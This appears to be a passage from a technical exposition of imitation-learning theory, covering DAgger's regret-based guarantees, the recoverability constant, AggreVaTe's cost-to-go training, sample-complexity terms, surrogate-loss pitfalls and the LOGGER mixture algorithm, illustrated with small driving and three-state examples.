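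Theorem 2.2 of Ross and colleagues uses this constant to turn disagreements into costs. Let the surrogate loss be the 0–1 loss, or any loss that is never below it, and let ε be the on-policy loss of π. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

### The proof

Let π_{1:t} be the combined policy in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. The learner drives the whole way under π_{1:T}, and the expert does under π_{1:0}. We can get from one to the other by moving the handover one step at a time, so

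J(π) − J(π*) = Σ_{t=1..T} [J(π_{1:t}) − J(π_{1:t−1})].

Take the term for t = 40. In both runs the learner drives for 39 steps, so the state at step 40 has the distribution d_π^40 in both, and from step 41 the expert drives in both. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at step 40. In general,

J(π_{1:t}) − J(π_{1:t−1}) = E_{s∼d_π^t}[Q_{T−t+1}(s, π) − Q_{T−t+1}(s, π*)].

If the learner and the expert choose the same action in s, the two costs-to-go are equal. If they choose differently, which happens with probability at most ℓ(s, π), the gap is at most u. Each term is therefore at most u · E_{s∼d_π^t}[ℓ(s, π)], and the T terms add up to at most uTε.

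This is the *performance difference argument*. Everything before u enters is an exact equation that holds for any two policies. A policy's extra cost relative to the expert is the sum, over the states the policy reaches, of the cost added by taking its action once and then following the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) credit the equation to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002) in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*.

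Janson's proof of the quadratic bound moves the handover in the same way, but with the expert acting first. When the learner acts first, the expert recovers from each mistake, so u bounds the cost the mistake adds. This version requires asking the expert about states from the learner's own runs. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) derives both versions from the same equation. For an error level ε, the expert-first bound is of order T²ε and the learner-first bound is of order uTε.

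For DAgger, the best policy in the sequence has an on-policy loss of at most ε_N + γ_N, so its extra cost is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N).

### From a harmless slip to a cliff edge

The table shows the theorem's limit on the extra cost for an on-policy loss of 0.01.

| Effect of one wrong action | u | Limit for T = 100 | Limit for T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as one disagreement | 1 | 1 | 2 |
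| The expert needs about five steps to recover | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nobody can undo it | T | 100 | 400 |

In the last row, doubling the length of the run quadruples the limit, so it grows quadratically again. The limit is also useless, because no policy can have a task cost above 100 in 100 steps.

The first row applies when the task cost is the number of disagreements. After a wrong action, the expert takes over and adds no further cost because it never disagrees with itself. The familiar statement that DAgger's error grows as Tε usually assumes a cost of this kind, as Spencer and colleagues point out. If the task has its own cost, such as time off the road, they consider recoverability a fundamental requirement.

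For the second row, Ross and colleagues give a condition under which u stays bounded however long the run is. After a wrong action, compare the distribution of states that the expert then meets with the one it would have met without the mistake. In a *rapidly mixing* system the gap between the two shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. Because costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected extra cost at any step can't exceed the gap. If four-fifths of the gap remains after each step, the damage is at most

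1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

In general, a gap that decays at rate δ gives a u of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)). Another sufficient condition, from Swamy and colleagues, is that one arbitrary action followed by H − 1 expert actions leads to the same distribution of states as H expert actions. The effect of a mistake then disappears completely within H steps.

The three-state example in which behaviour cloning did badly has a u of only 1, because an expert placed in the bad state s2 would move to s1 at once and lose a single step's reward. Swamy and colleagues call this kind of problem LOOP. In one run out of ten, the cloned policy stayed in s2 and disagreed with the expert at all 100 steps, so its on-policy loss is 0.1, compared with the 0.001 measured on the expert's states. The theorem limits its extra cost to 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the actual shortfall is 9.9.

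Swamy and colleagues contrast LOOP with CLIFF, where one mistake leads to a state that no action can leave, so asking the expert what to do there doesn't help. Suppose a learner falls off the cliff with probability κ at each step. The calculation is the same as for the sequence learner that never recovers from its first mistake, and for κ = 0.01 it gives an expected cost of about 37 over 100 steps. To bring the expected cost down to 1, κ has to be about 1 in 5,000 for 100 steps and about 1 in 20,000 for 200 steps.

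Other algorithms share this difficulty with DAgger. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some unrecoverable problems a fixed classification error leads to a cost that grows with T², even if the learner trains on the states it visits. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) start from an earlier lower bound of the same kind, which holds for any learner that can query the expert, and then assume recoverability to study when interaction helps.

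An engineer can sometimes reduce u by changing the task, for example by adding a guardrail to a mountain road. In the racing game that Ross and colleagues used to test DAgger, the track floats in space, but the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so a fall does little more than delay the kart briefly.

### Training on the expert's cost-to-go

The theorem's bound counts every disagreement as adding u, the worst case, to the task cost. DAgger's training loss also weights all disagreements equally, which matters when the policy class is too limited to avoid them all.

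Suppose the dataset has 10,000 states. Policy A disagrees with the expert in 500 of them, all on a wide road where each wrong action adds 0.1 to the cost-to-go. Policy B disagrees in 100, all at a cliff edge where each wrong action adds 50. B's loss is 0.01 and A's is 0.05, so DAgger selects B. But B's wrong actions add an average of 0.5 to the cost-to-go over the dataset, while A's add 0.005.

Ross and Bagnell's 2014 algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on these costs instead. Without the optional help from the expert at the start of each run, it works as follows:

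1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π_1.
2. In round i, pick a step t at random and let π_i drive until step t.
3. Take some action a in the state s reached there. It may be a random one.
4. Let the expert drive to the end of the run, and record the total cost from step t onwards.
5. Add the state, the step, the action and the cost to D. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the round has enough examples.
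6. Train π_{i+1} on all of D to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, and begin the next round.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

Each example contains the cost of only one action. A simple way to train on such data is to fit a function that predicts the cost-to-go of any action in any state, then choose the action with the lowest predicted cost.

In SEARN's original form, the current policy finishes the run after each trial action, but users often take a shortcut and let the expert finish instead. Ross and Bagnell's analysis justifies this shortcut theoretically.

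The online game is the same as before, except that the loss in round i is now the expected cost-to-go,

ℓ_i(π) = E_{t, s∼d_{π_i}^t}[Q_{T−t+1}(s, π)],

with t drawn uniformly from 1 to T. Putting this loss into the performance difference equation makes the factor u unnecessary. With unlimited data in each round, the best policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_class + γ_N),

where γ_N is the average regret measured in cost-to-go. The term ε_class plays the part of the hindsight loss. For the best fixed policy in the class, it is the average amount by which the chosen action's cost-to-go exceeds that of the best action available in the same state. Cliffs remain dangerous, since one wrong action at the edge can still add almost T to a state's contribution. But a harmless disagreement no longer counts as if it had happened there.

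Ross and Bagnell call this a *regret reduction* because ε_class measures the shortfall from the best possible choices, whereas DAgger's *error reduction* depends on how often the policy disagrees with the expert. The two differ most when the expert is unpredictable. If a pilot passes trees on the left or the right at random, and both sides are equally good, no policy can match the pilot's choice more than half the time. Either choice still has the lowest possible cost-to-go, so these states add nothing to ε_class. In a toy drone simulation by Swamy and colleagues, a drone trained with DAgger to match the expert's average action flew into the first tree, because the average of left and right is straight ahead.

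AggreVaTe can also do better than the expert. If the expert habitually brakes too late, braking earlier has a lower cost-to-go than the expert's action, and the performance difference is negative. DAgger would count braking earlier as a mistake.

Leaving the regret terms aside, AggreVaTe's guarantee is never worse than DAgger's. In any state, a policy's extra cost-to-go relative to the expert's action is at most u times its surrogate loss, so on the same states the best policy's average extra cost-to-go is at most uε_N. The older theory established only that the guarantee is no worse. Proofs that cost-to-go feedback can be strictly better on some problems came later.

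### What the feedback costs

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action, while AggreVaTe needs a way to measure what happens after an action is taken. Viano and colleagues note that it is unclear how to estimate the expert's cost-to-go directly when the learner never observes rewards, as is usual in imitation learning.

Even if the learner can observe costs, AggreVaTe collects data slowly. Ten runs of 100 steps give DAgger 1,000 labeled states but give AggreVaTe only ten cost estimates, because each estimate takes the rest of a run. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training with the ordinary imitation loss until the policy is reasonable, then refining it with AggreVaTe. They consider slow data collection less of a problem in structured prediction, where a program can often calculate the expert's cost-to-go quickly from the correct answer.

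The version of the algorithm in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an oracle that returns the expert's cost-to-go. The algorithm needs these values only for states that the learner reaches in its own runs, and it makes one request for each possible action in each round. For a car, a simulator could be the oracle. On a real mountain road, step 3 would occasionally require turning the wheel at random near the drop.

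Prediction errors also add to the task cost. For the simple regression method with random exploration, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra cost contains the square root of the regression error, so halving the guaranteed extra cost requires cutting that error to a quarter. Ross and Bagnell note that other training methods avoid the square root.

A more basic weakness is that the cost-to-go assumes the expert acts from the next step on. Ross and Bagnell describe two roads to the same destination, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the ridge safely, so at the junction the ridge has the lower cost-to-go. If no policy in the class can drive along it, AggreVaTe may still train a policy that turns onto the ridge and later falls off, even though other policies in the class would have arrived safely by the longer road.

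### Can an engineer know u beforehand?

Recordings of the expert aren't enough to determine u, because they contain few or no wrong actions. The definition of u also covers every action in every state the learner might reach, and nobody knows those states before training. The cost function is often unknown as well.

The last of these problems has a partial solution. Swamy and colleagues define recoverability for the expert and a whole class of possible cost functions, so that u is the worst case over the class. An engineer who doesn't know the true cost can still bound u, provided the class contains that cost. The mixing condition works this way, since it limits the damage for every cost between 0 and 1. But u may be larger when the class is wider.

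With a simulator, an engineer can measure the damage directly by forcing a wrong action, letting the expert take over and comparing the cost with that of an undisturbed run. This gives good estimates of typical damage but not of the maximum. If a wrong action is disastrous in only one state in 10,000, a set of 1,000 tests on randomly chosen states has about a 90% chance of missing every such state.

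The proof can use the average damage per disagreement instead of the maximum. If ū is this average over the learner's own states, the performance difference equation gives an extra cost of exactly ūTε with the 0–1 loss. Tests can estimate ū, although rare disasters make that estimate unreliable too. But an engineer who can run the learner and observe its costs could measure J(π) directly. A known limit on u is most valuable when such trials are too dangerous or the cost can't be observed. The limit then has to come from knowledge of the task, such as how quickly a car returns to its lane.

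*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a related quantity without asking the expert. It trains a model to predict how the environment will respond to actions. Starting from a state of interest, the current policy acts inside this model for five steps, and a second network scores how closely the last three steps resemble the expert's behaviour. The highest of these scores is the state's recoverability. The researchers use it to prioritise collecting data from states where the model is uncertain but the policy seems able to recover.

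This score can't replace u in the theorem. It measures resemblance to the expert rather than cost, covers only the next few steps, and depends on a model that may be wrong in the unfamiliar states that mistakes lead to. It also measures the learner's ability to recover, while u measures the expert's.

It is unsettled which of the two abilities matters more. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) leaves open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner can't copy the expert. For example, a rally driver may get out of a skid in two seconds, which keeps u small. A learner that can't reproduce the manoeuvre keeps skidding and disagrees with the driver at every step, so the damage shows up in the bound as a larger ε instead of a larger u.

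## How many training rounds and expert labels does the guarantee need?

The bound ε_N + γ_N assumes that the learner chooses every action from the first round, and that each round has so many runs that every policy's loss is known exactly. In practice, the expert often acts in place of the learner for part of the early training, and a round may consist of a single run. Ross and colleagues add a term to the bound for each of these differences, and these two terms largely determine how much training the guarantee needs.

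### Letting the expert drive part of the time

In DAgger's general form, the expert chooses some of the actions to keep early policies out of irrelevant states. In round i the car follows the mixture

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i,

where π̂_i is the latest trained policy. At every step the expert steers with probability β_i and π̂_i steers otherwise. Whoever steers, the expert labels all the states. With the usual choice of β_1 = 1, nobody has to invent a starting policy. After the first round β_i can drop to zero at once or shrink gradually.

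Mixing disturbs the derivation, because the engineer now measures π̂_i's loss on states that the mixture reached, while the finished controller will drive alone. Lemma 4.1 limits how far apart the two state distributions can be:

‖d_{π_i} − d_{π̂_i}‖₁ ≤ 2Tβ_i.

The left-hand side is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no state in common.

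To prove the lemma, imagine tossing T coins before the run to settle who steers at each step. With probability (1 − β_i)^T the expert never gets a turn, and the run is then an ordinary run of π̂_i. Let d be the distribution of states in all the other runs. Then

d_{π_i} = (1 − β_i)^T d_{π̂_i} + [1 − (1 − β_i)^T] d.

Subtracting d_{π̂_i} from both sides leaves [1 − (1 − β_i)^T] (d − d_{π̂_i}) on the right. The factor in square brackets is the probability that the expert chooses at least one of the actions, which is at most Tβ_i. The distance between d and d_{π̂_i} is at most 2, and multiplying the two bounds gives the lemma.

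For β_i = 0.001 and T = 100, the expert chooses at least one action in 9.5% of runs, so the distance is at most 0.19, slightly below the lemma's bound of 0.2. If β_i is above 1/T, the lemma doesn't help, because its bound is larger than 2 and the distance can never exceed 2.

Now suppose that losses lie between 0 and ℓ_max. Measuring π̂_i's loss on the mixture's states instead of its own changes the result by at most 2ℓ_max · min(1, Tβ_i). The derivation becomes

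min_i L(π̂_i) ≤ (1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} E_{s∼d_{π̂_i}}[ℓ(s, π̂_i)]

≤ (1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} { E_{s∼d_{π_i}}[ℓ(s, π̂_i)] + 2ℓ_max · min(1, Tβ_i) }

= ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N) Σ_{i=1..N} min(1, Tβ_i),

where ε_N and γ_N now refer to losses on the states that the mixtures reach. If β_i never increases, let n_β be the last round in which it is above 1/T. Each round up to n_β adds 1 to the final sum and each later round adds Tβ_i, so the last term equals

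(2ℓ_max/N) [n_β + T Σ_{i=n_β+1..N} β_i].

This is the penalty in Theorem 4.1. For example, if T = 100 and the expert's share halves every round, then β_i = 0.5^(i−1). The share is 0.0156 in round 7 and 0.0078 in round 8, so n_β is 7. The shares from round 8 onwards add up to 0.0156. Multiplying this by T gives 1.56, and adding n_β brings the bracket to about 8.6. The table compares this schedule with two others for ℓ_max = 1. Its last column uses 1/T as the target because a loss of 1/T per step is one mistake per run.

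| Expert's share of the actions | Bracket | Penalty after 100 rounds | Rounds until the penalty is 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of round 1, nothing later | 1 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Halves every round | 8.6 | 0.17 | 1,700 |
| Falls by a tenth every round | 54 | 1.07 | 10,700 |

For any schedule of the form β_i = (1 − α)^(i−1), Ross and colleagues bound the bracket by (ln T + 1)/α, so the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than T. The expert's help may also lower ε_N by keeping the car on the road, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much.

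### From sampled runs to the true loss

With m runs per round, the engineer can only estimate each policy's loss. The hindsight loss becomes ε̂_N, the lowest average loss that any fixed policy in the class has on the pooled data. This is an ordinary training loss that the engineer can calculate. The regret γ_N is also measured on the sampled losses. The bound still needs a limit on how far π̂_i's average loss on its m runs can fall below its true expected loss.

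The usual formulas for sampling error assume independent samples. DAgger's samples are dependent because an unlucky third round changes the fourth policy and all the data that follow. But each policy π̂_i is already fixed when its own runs begin. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) uses the same fact in the standard setting, where the learner's choice in each round depends only on past samples.

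Let Y_ij be the true expected loss of π̂_i on the mixture's states minus its average loss on run j of round i. The expected value of Y_ij is zero whatever happened in earlier runs, so the running total of these terms is a *martingale*. It behaves like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets and expects to gain nothing, even when choosing each stake based on earlier results.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can stray. The average of K terms, each between −ℓ_max and ℓ_max, exceeds ℓ_max · √(2 ln(1/δ)/K) with probability at most δ. Here K is mN, the total number of runs. Theorem 4.2 follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

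min_i L(π̂_i) ≤ ε̂_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N) [n_β + T Σ_{i=n_β+1..N} β_i] + ℓ_max · √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)).

The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives the same square-root term, with one example per round, for independent data from a single fixed distribution, and credits it to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2004). DAgger changes the distribution in every round, but this doesn't increase the term. With a fixed distribution and convex losses, a learner can average the parameters from all its rounds into one predictor that also meets the bound. Averaging doesn't give DAgger the same guarantee, because the on-policy loss isn't convex.

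The term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. At 95% confidence, with ℓ_max = 1, shrinking it to 0.01 takes 2 ln(20)/0.01², or about 60,000 runs. If a run has 100 steps and lasts ten seconds, that is a week of continuous driving, and the expert has to label six million states. Raising the confidence to 99.9% with the term still at 0.01 takes only 2.3 times as many runs.

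Each run counts as a single sample, however many states it contains, because those states may all be similar. Labeling one random step per run would give the same square-root term.

The sampling term must shrink as 1/T to keep its contribution at one mistake per run, so the number of runs must grow with T². Theorem 3.3 therefore requires on the order of T² log(1/δ) rounds, with a fixed number of runs in each, and bounds the on-policy loss by ε̂_N + O(1/T). If the expert labels every state, the number of labels grows with T³ and reaches 48 million for 200 steps.

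Theorem 3.4 gives the corresponding guarantee for the task cost, J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε̂_N + O(1), where u is the recoverability constant. Each unit of on-policy loss can now add uT to the task cost, so the number of rounds rises to order u²T² log(1/δ). For T = 100 and u = 5, reducing the sampling term's contribution to the task cost to 1 takes about 1.5 million runs.

The T² arises because the guarantee must hold with high probability for a single training run. The sampling errors cancel when averaged over many runs. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (2018) gives such an averaged bound for strongly convex losses, with a regret term of order (ln N)/N and no separate sampling term.

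### Rounds and runs are separate budgets

The sampling term depends only on the total number of runs, mN, so it is the same for 60,000 rounds of one run each as for 100 rounds of 600 runs each. The regret term depends only on the number of rounds, N, so extra runs per round can't make up for too few rounds.

The number of rounds needed to make the regret term small depends on the shape of the loss. For strongly convex losses, Follow-the-Leader's average regret over N rounds is at most (G²/2κ) · (ln N + 1)/N, because late batches can change the best policy only slightly.

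If the loss is convex but has flat stretches, a single batch may move the best policy a long way, so the learner has to limit its step size. *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning* (Yan, Boots and Cheng, 2020) considers algorithms with a total regret of at most R²/η + ηG²N/2, where η is the step size and R measures the size of the policy class. Small steps increase the first term because the learner adapts slowly, while large steps increase the second because each batch changes the policy too much. The best step size gives an average regret of at most RG · √(2/N).

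Suppose that the constants G²/2κ and RG are both 1. Bringing the average regret down to 1/T then takes the following numbers of rounds.

| Steps T | Strongly convex loss | Convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 760 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | 2,000,000 |

This is why Ross and colleagues need only about T rounds, rather than T², under strong convexity. The constants also matter. In their racing-game experiment, the regularisation term in the training objective guarantees a curvature of only 0.001. If G is 1, the factor G²/2κ is then 500, and the 760 rounds become about 725,000. The real curvature may well be higher, but we can't assume that when applying the guarantee.

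With the more favourable constants, an engineer could train for 760 rounds of 79 runs each, with the expert driving only in the first round. For T = 100, the bound on mistakes per run is then 100 · ε̂_N plus about 2.3 from the regret, mixing and sampling terms.

When the expert is a person, labelling takes up working time, and each round means waiting for the answers before training the next policy. Li and Zhang therefore count labels and rounds separately. They give two algorithms that need on the order of u²T²/Δ² labels to reduce the part of the extra cost due to limited training to Δ. The basic algorithm also needs on the order of u²T²/Δ² rounds, but the other needs only uT²/Δ because it uses extra driving and labelling to predict the next loss. For u = 5, T = 100 and Δ = 1, ignoring constants and other factors, both need 250,000 labels, but the basic algorithm needs 250,000 rounds and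 the other needs 50,000. By the same count, behaviour cloning needs one round and 100 million labels.

### Can the number of runs come down to order T?

Ross and colleagues prove that about T rounds are enough with unlimited runs per round, up to logarithmic factors. With a finite sample of runs, they prove only the T² count. They suggest that strong convexity may reduce the total to order T log(T/δ) runs, citing Kakade and Tewari's *On the Generalization Ability of Online Strongly Convex Programming Algorithms*.

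Kakade and Tewari track the difference between the learner's loss and the best predictor's loss on the same example. As the learner approaches the best predictor, an easy or hard example affects both losses almost equally, so the variance of the difference shrinks. An inequality that uses this shrinking variance gives a sampling error of order (√ln N)/N instead of 1/√N.

Their theorem doesn't transfer directly to DAgger because it assumes that every round has the same expected loss function, whereas DAgger's changes with each policy. A second obstacle, which they note, is that the learner's average loss by itself generally converges no faster than 1/√N, so a fast bound would have to start from the true hindsight loss ε_N, which the engineer can't observe, rather than the training loss ε̂_N.

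Yan and colleagues later proved a fast rate for imitation learning with sampled losses that change from round to round. The losses must be convex, smooth and nonnegative, but needn't be strongly convex. Let ξ measure the loss of the best policy in the class. The average on-policy loss then exceeds ε_N by at most order 1/N + √(ξ/N), up to logarithmic factors, both in expectation and with high probability. The proof uses the fact that a smooth, nonnegative loss can't be steep where it is close to zero, since it would otherwise dip below zero. A class that nearly fits the expert therefore produces small gradients, which reduce both the regret and the sampling noise.

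If ξ is of order 1/T or smaller, about T rounds are enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the excess to 0.01 takes 100 rounds for ξ = 0, about 260 for ξ = 0.01 and about 10,000 for ξ = 1. In *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*, Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) also remove the logarithm from DAgger's regret when the class contains the expert. Under a weaker form of strong convexity, they prove that the total regret stays below a constant no matter how long training lasts.

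### Why twenty rounds can be enough

Ross and colleagues trained for 20 rounds in their experiments. In the racing game, each round after the first was one lap of about 1,000 steps with the learner driving. For 20 laps at 95% confidence and ℓ_max = 1, the mixing penalty is 0.1 and the sampling term is 0.55. Together, these terms raise the bound in Theorem 4.2 to about 650 wrong actions per lap before adding the regret and the training loss. In the experiment, however, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

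Other measurements are just as far from the theoretical budgets. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that DAgger needed about 640 to 3,400 labels on average to match the expert at balancing a simulated double pendulum, depending on how much expert data training began with. The number of labels varied widely between repetitions. Yan and colleagues cite an off-road car that learned to imitate a planning program in three rounds.

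The amounts of training in the theorems are sufficient for every problem that meets their assumptions, and an easy problem may need far less. Some of the excess comes from loose bounds in the proofs. For losses between 0 and ℓ_max, both the mixing penalty and the sampling term are twice as large as they need to be, so 15,000 runs would suffice instead of 60,000. Yan and colleagues attribute much of the rest to treating the losses as if an adversary chose them. In imitation learning, however, the same expert labels every round, and the states change gradually as the policy changes.

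They tested this explanation by training for 500 rounds on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. They controlled how closely the learner could fit the expert by limiting the size of its weights. The average loss fell at a rate closer to 1/N with looser limits, and only slightly faster than 1/√N with the tightest. The pattern was similar when they trained a whole neural network, which their theorem doesn't cover.

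The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says DAgger's bounds rest on no-regret and reduction assumptions "rather than guaranteeing finite-data performance". Theorem 4.2 is technically a finite-data guarantee, but after 20 laps it rules out very little.

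## Can a learner actually achieve vanishing regret here?

The training-time estimates relied on regret bounds that hold only for losses of a certain shape. The Follow-the-Leader bound, (G²/2κ) · (ln N + 1)/N, requires the loss to have curvature of at least κ. If κ is zero, the bound is infinite, and the actual regret may never fall.

### When the leader keeps changing

Suppose the class contains only two policies, Left and Right, and an adversary fixes their losses in advance.

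| Round | Loss of Left | Loss of Right | Total for Left | Total for Right | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Right |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Left |

The pattern of rounds 2 and 3 then repeats. Follow-the-Leader always switches to the policy that is about to do badly, so its loss is 1 in every round from the second onwards. After 101 rounds its total loss is at least 100, while always using Right would have given a total of 50. The average regret stays at about one half.

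Now let the learner put a weight w on Right and 1 − w on Left, with the weighted average of their losses as its loss. This loss is linear in w, so the best w is always 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the totals can flip it from one to the other.

*Follow-the-Regularised-Leader* prevents these jumps by adding a penalty, here (w − ½)²/(2η), to the total loss before minimising. If D is Right's total loss minus Left's, the minimum is at w = ½ − ηD. D alternates between −½ and ½, so for η = 0.1 the weight alternates between 0.55 and 0.45, and the loss in each round is 0.55 instead of 1. The regret per round is about η/2. Setting η to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds, makes this regret 0.05 for 100 rounds and 0.005 for 10,000.

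Flat losses also occur without an adversary. Yan and colleagues point out that squared error often lacks curvature in the policy's parameters, either because the states are too similar or because the policy has many parameters. Ross and colleagues' kart controller used 1,425 image features (three colour values for each of 475 pixels), but one lap gave only about 1,000 states, so some changes to its weights leave every steering command on that lap unchanged.

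The regularisation term in their training objective, a small penalty on the squared weights, supplies the missing curvature. Its coefficient relative to the average loss stays fixed as data accumulates, so Follow-the-Leader keeps its faster rate. But the hindsight loss ε_N then also includes the penalty on the best policy.

### Surrogate losses can favour the wrong policy

The 0–1 loss is harder to fix. A slight change to a steering rule's weights usually leaves its number of disagreements with the expert unchanged, but the number jumps when the rule's choice flips in some state. The loss is therefore neither convex nor continuous in the weights, and its slope doesn't show how to adjust them.

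Engineers therefore train on convex surrogates. Write y = +1 if the expert steers right and −1 if the expert steers left, and let the policy steer by the sign of a score f. The product m = yf is positive when they agree. Three common surrogates are

- hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m);
- squared loss, (1 − m)²;
- log loss, log₂(1 + e^(−m)).

Each surrogate loss is at least 1 whenever the policy disagrees with the expert, so the reduction applies. But a surrogate can rank policies very differently from the 0–1 loss.

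Suppose a dataset has 100 states, and x is the car's distance to the left of the lane's centre. In 90 states x is 1 and the expert steers right. In the other 10 x is 20, because the car is on an exit ramp, and the expert steers left. The learner has a single weight w, and steers right when wx is positive and left when it is negative. Since x is always positive, a learner with a positive w always steers right and disagrees with the expert in 10 states, while one with a negative w always steers left and disagrees in 90.

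The hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, where it averages 0.945, so training selects the policy that is wrong in 90 states. The ten distant states outweigh the others because x multiplies their scores by 20. Minimizing squared loss or log loss also gives a negative w.

The guarantee is still correct, since an error rate of 0.9 is below 0.945. But it is weak, even though the class contains a policy with an error rate of 0.1. Li and Zhang warn of this problem for any class that can't reproduce the expert, so they study regret in the classification loss itself.

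The choice of surrogate also affects the regret rate. Hinge loss is piecewise linear, as is the absolute error some engineers use for continuous steering, so the standard theorems give only the 1/√N rate. Yan and colleagues suggest smoothing the corner where the pieces meet. If the policy class is expressive enough, their faster rate then applies until the policy gets very close to the expert.

### Neural networks and imperfect retraining

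Retraining a large model on all the data rarely finds the exact minimum, but the harm is limited when the losses are strongly convex. If the average training loss is e above the minimum, the policy's parameters lie within √(2e/κ) of the true leader's, so its loss in the next round is at most G√(2e/κ) higher than the leader's. With G = κ = 1 and e = 0.0001, imperfect retraining adds at most 0.014 to the average regret, or 1.4 mistakes in a 100-step run.

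This calculation fails for a neural network, whose loss isn't convex in its parameters. Two networks with almost equal training loss may steer differently in states the dataset doesn't cover, and the next round may consist mostly of those states.

The engineer can still measure the average on-policy loss over all rounds, but the theory no longer guarantees that it will fall. If it stays high, the engineer can't easily tell whether the class contains no good policy or training has failed to find one, because computing ε_N would require finding the best network.

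### A task on which every proper learner fails

Li and Zhang proved in 2022 that no *proper* learner can achieve vanishing regret directly in the 0–1 loss on every task. A proper learner may choose its policies at random, but each one must belong to the given class.

Their Theorem 4 uses a task with three states and at least three steps. From the start state s0, the action Left leads to sL and Right leads to sR. The learner then stays in that state until the end, whatever it does. The expert chooses Left in s0, Right in sL and Left in sR. The policy class contains two policies, "always Left" and "always Right". For T = 100, their losses are as follows.

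| Policy that acts | Its own loss | Loss of the other policy on the same states |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Always Right | 1 | 0 |

Always Left agrees with the expert once, in s0, and then disagrees 99 times in sL. Always Right disagrees at every step. In each round the two policies' losses add up to 1, so the better fixed policy has an average loss of at most 0.5. The learner's average loss is at least 0.99, so its average regret is at least 0.49 however many rounds it plays. For general T the average regret is at least (T − 2)/(2T), so total regret grows in proportion to N. Follow-the-Leader keeps alternating between the two policies, much as in the first example, although no adversary chooses the losses here.

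Random choice doesn't help either. In ordinary online classification, the adversary must fix the losses before seeing the result of the learner's coin toss, so a learner that tosses a coin between Left and Right is correct half the time. Here, whichever policy the coin selects then produces the states where that policy is wrong. Li and Zhang compare this to Cover's 1966 result, in which an adversary who sees the learner's random choices can force regret proportional to N.

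This game doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem, because the theorem assumes a no-regret algorithm or a strongly convex loss, and neither is possible here. The identity behind the theorem still holds, so hindsight loss and regret add up to the average on-policy loss, which is at least 0.99.

A convex surrogate would make the regret vanish without improving the controller. Suppose the learner picks one number z between −1 and 1 for all states, goes right if z is zero or above, and trains with squared error on the expert's labels, +1 for Right and −1 for Left. Follow-the-Leader sets z to the average label so far. Going left produces almost only +1 labels and going right only −1 labels, so z approaches 0. The average regret tends to zero, but the hindsight loss tends to 1 because no single number fits an even mixture of +1 and −1, so the sum ε_N + γ_N is no better than before.

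### LOGGER: a new draw at every step

Li and Zhang's remedy goes outside the policy class by drawing a new policy at every step instead of once per run. In the three-state task, a learner that chooses Left with probability ½ at each step enters sL in half the runs and sR in the other half. It is wrong half the time in every state, so its loss is 0.5. On the same states, always choosing Left would give a loss of 0.495 and always choosing Right 0.505, so the regret is 0.005. Raising the probability of Left to about 0.505 reduces the regret to zero.

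This controller still makes 50 mistakes in 100 steps. Zero regret means only that neither fixed policy would have done better on the states the controller visited.

LOGGER (Linear Loss Aggregation) applies the idea to any finite class. It gives each policy h a weight w_h, with the weights adding up to 1, and at every step draws the policy that acts from these probabilities. For a fixed set of states, the loss of the mixture π_w is

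ℓ_i(π_w) = Σ_h w_h · ℓ_i(h),

which is linear in the weights even though each ℓ_i(h) is a 0–1 loss. Regularised methods for linear losses have an average regret of order √(ln B / N) for a class of B policies.

The learner has to draw a policy at every step for the losses to match the task cost. Li and Zhang found an error of this kind in a 2017 analysis by Sun and colleagues, which used a mixture that draws one policy per run. In the three-state task with equal weights, such a mixture has a task cost 99 higher than the expert's, but the loss in that analysis implies a difference of 49.5. That loss is calculated as if the learner drew a new policy at each state, when the learner is still following the policy that led it there.

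A simple implementation would store one weight per policy. For a billion policies, ln B is only about 21, so the regret bound is fine, but every round would require a billion updates. Li and Zhang avoid this with two assumptions:

- The learner has a *cost-sensitive classification oracle*. Given states with a cost for each action, this procedure returns the policy in the class with the lowest average cost.
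- The learner knows a small set of *separator examples*, states chosen so that any two policies in the class act differently in at least one of them. In the three-state task, s0 alone is enough.

LOGGER-M, the basic algorithm, assigns random losses to the actions in the separator states, adds these states to the data and calls the oracle. It repeats this many times with fresh random losses and gives each returned policy an equal share of the mixture. If two policies are nearly tied for best on the data, the oracle returns each about half the time, whereas it returns a clearly better policy nearly every time. The mixture weights therefore shift gradually as the data change, as they do under regularisation.

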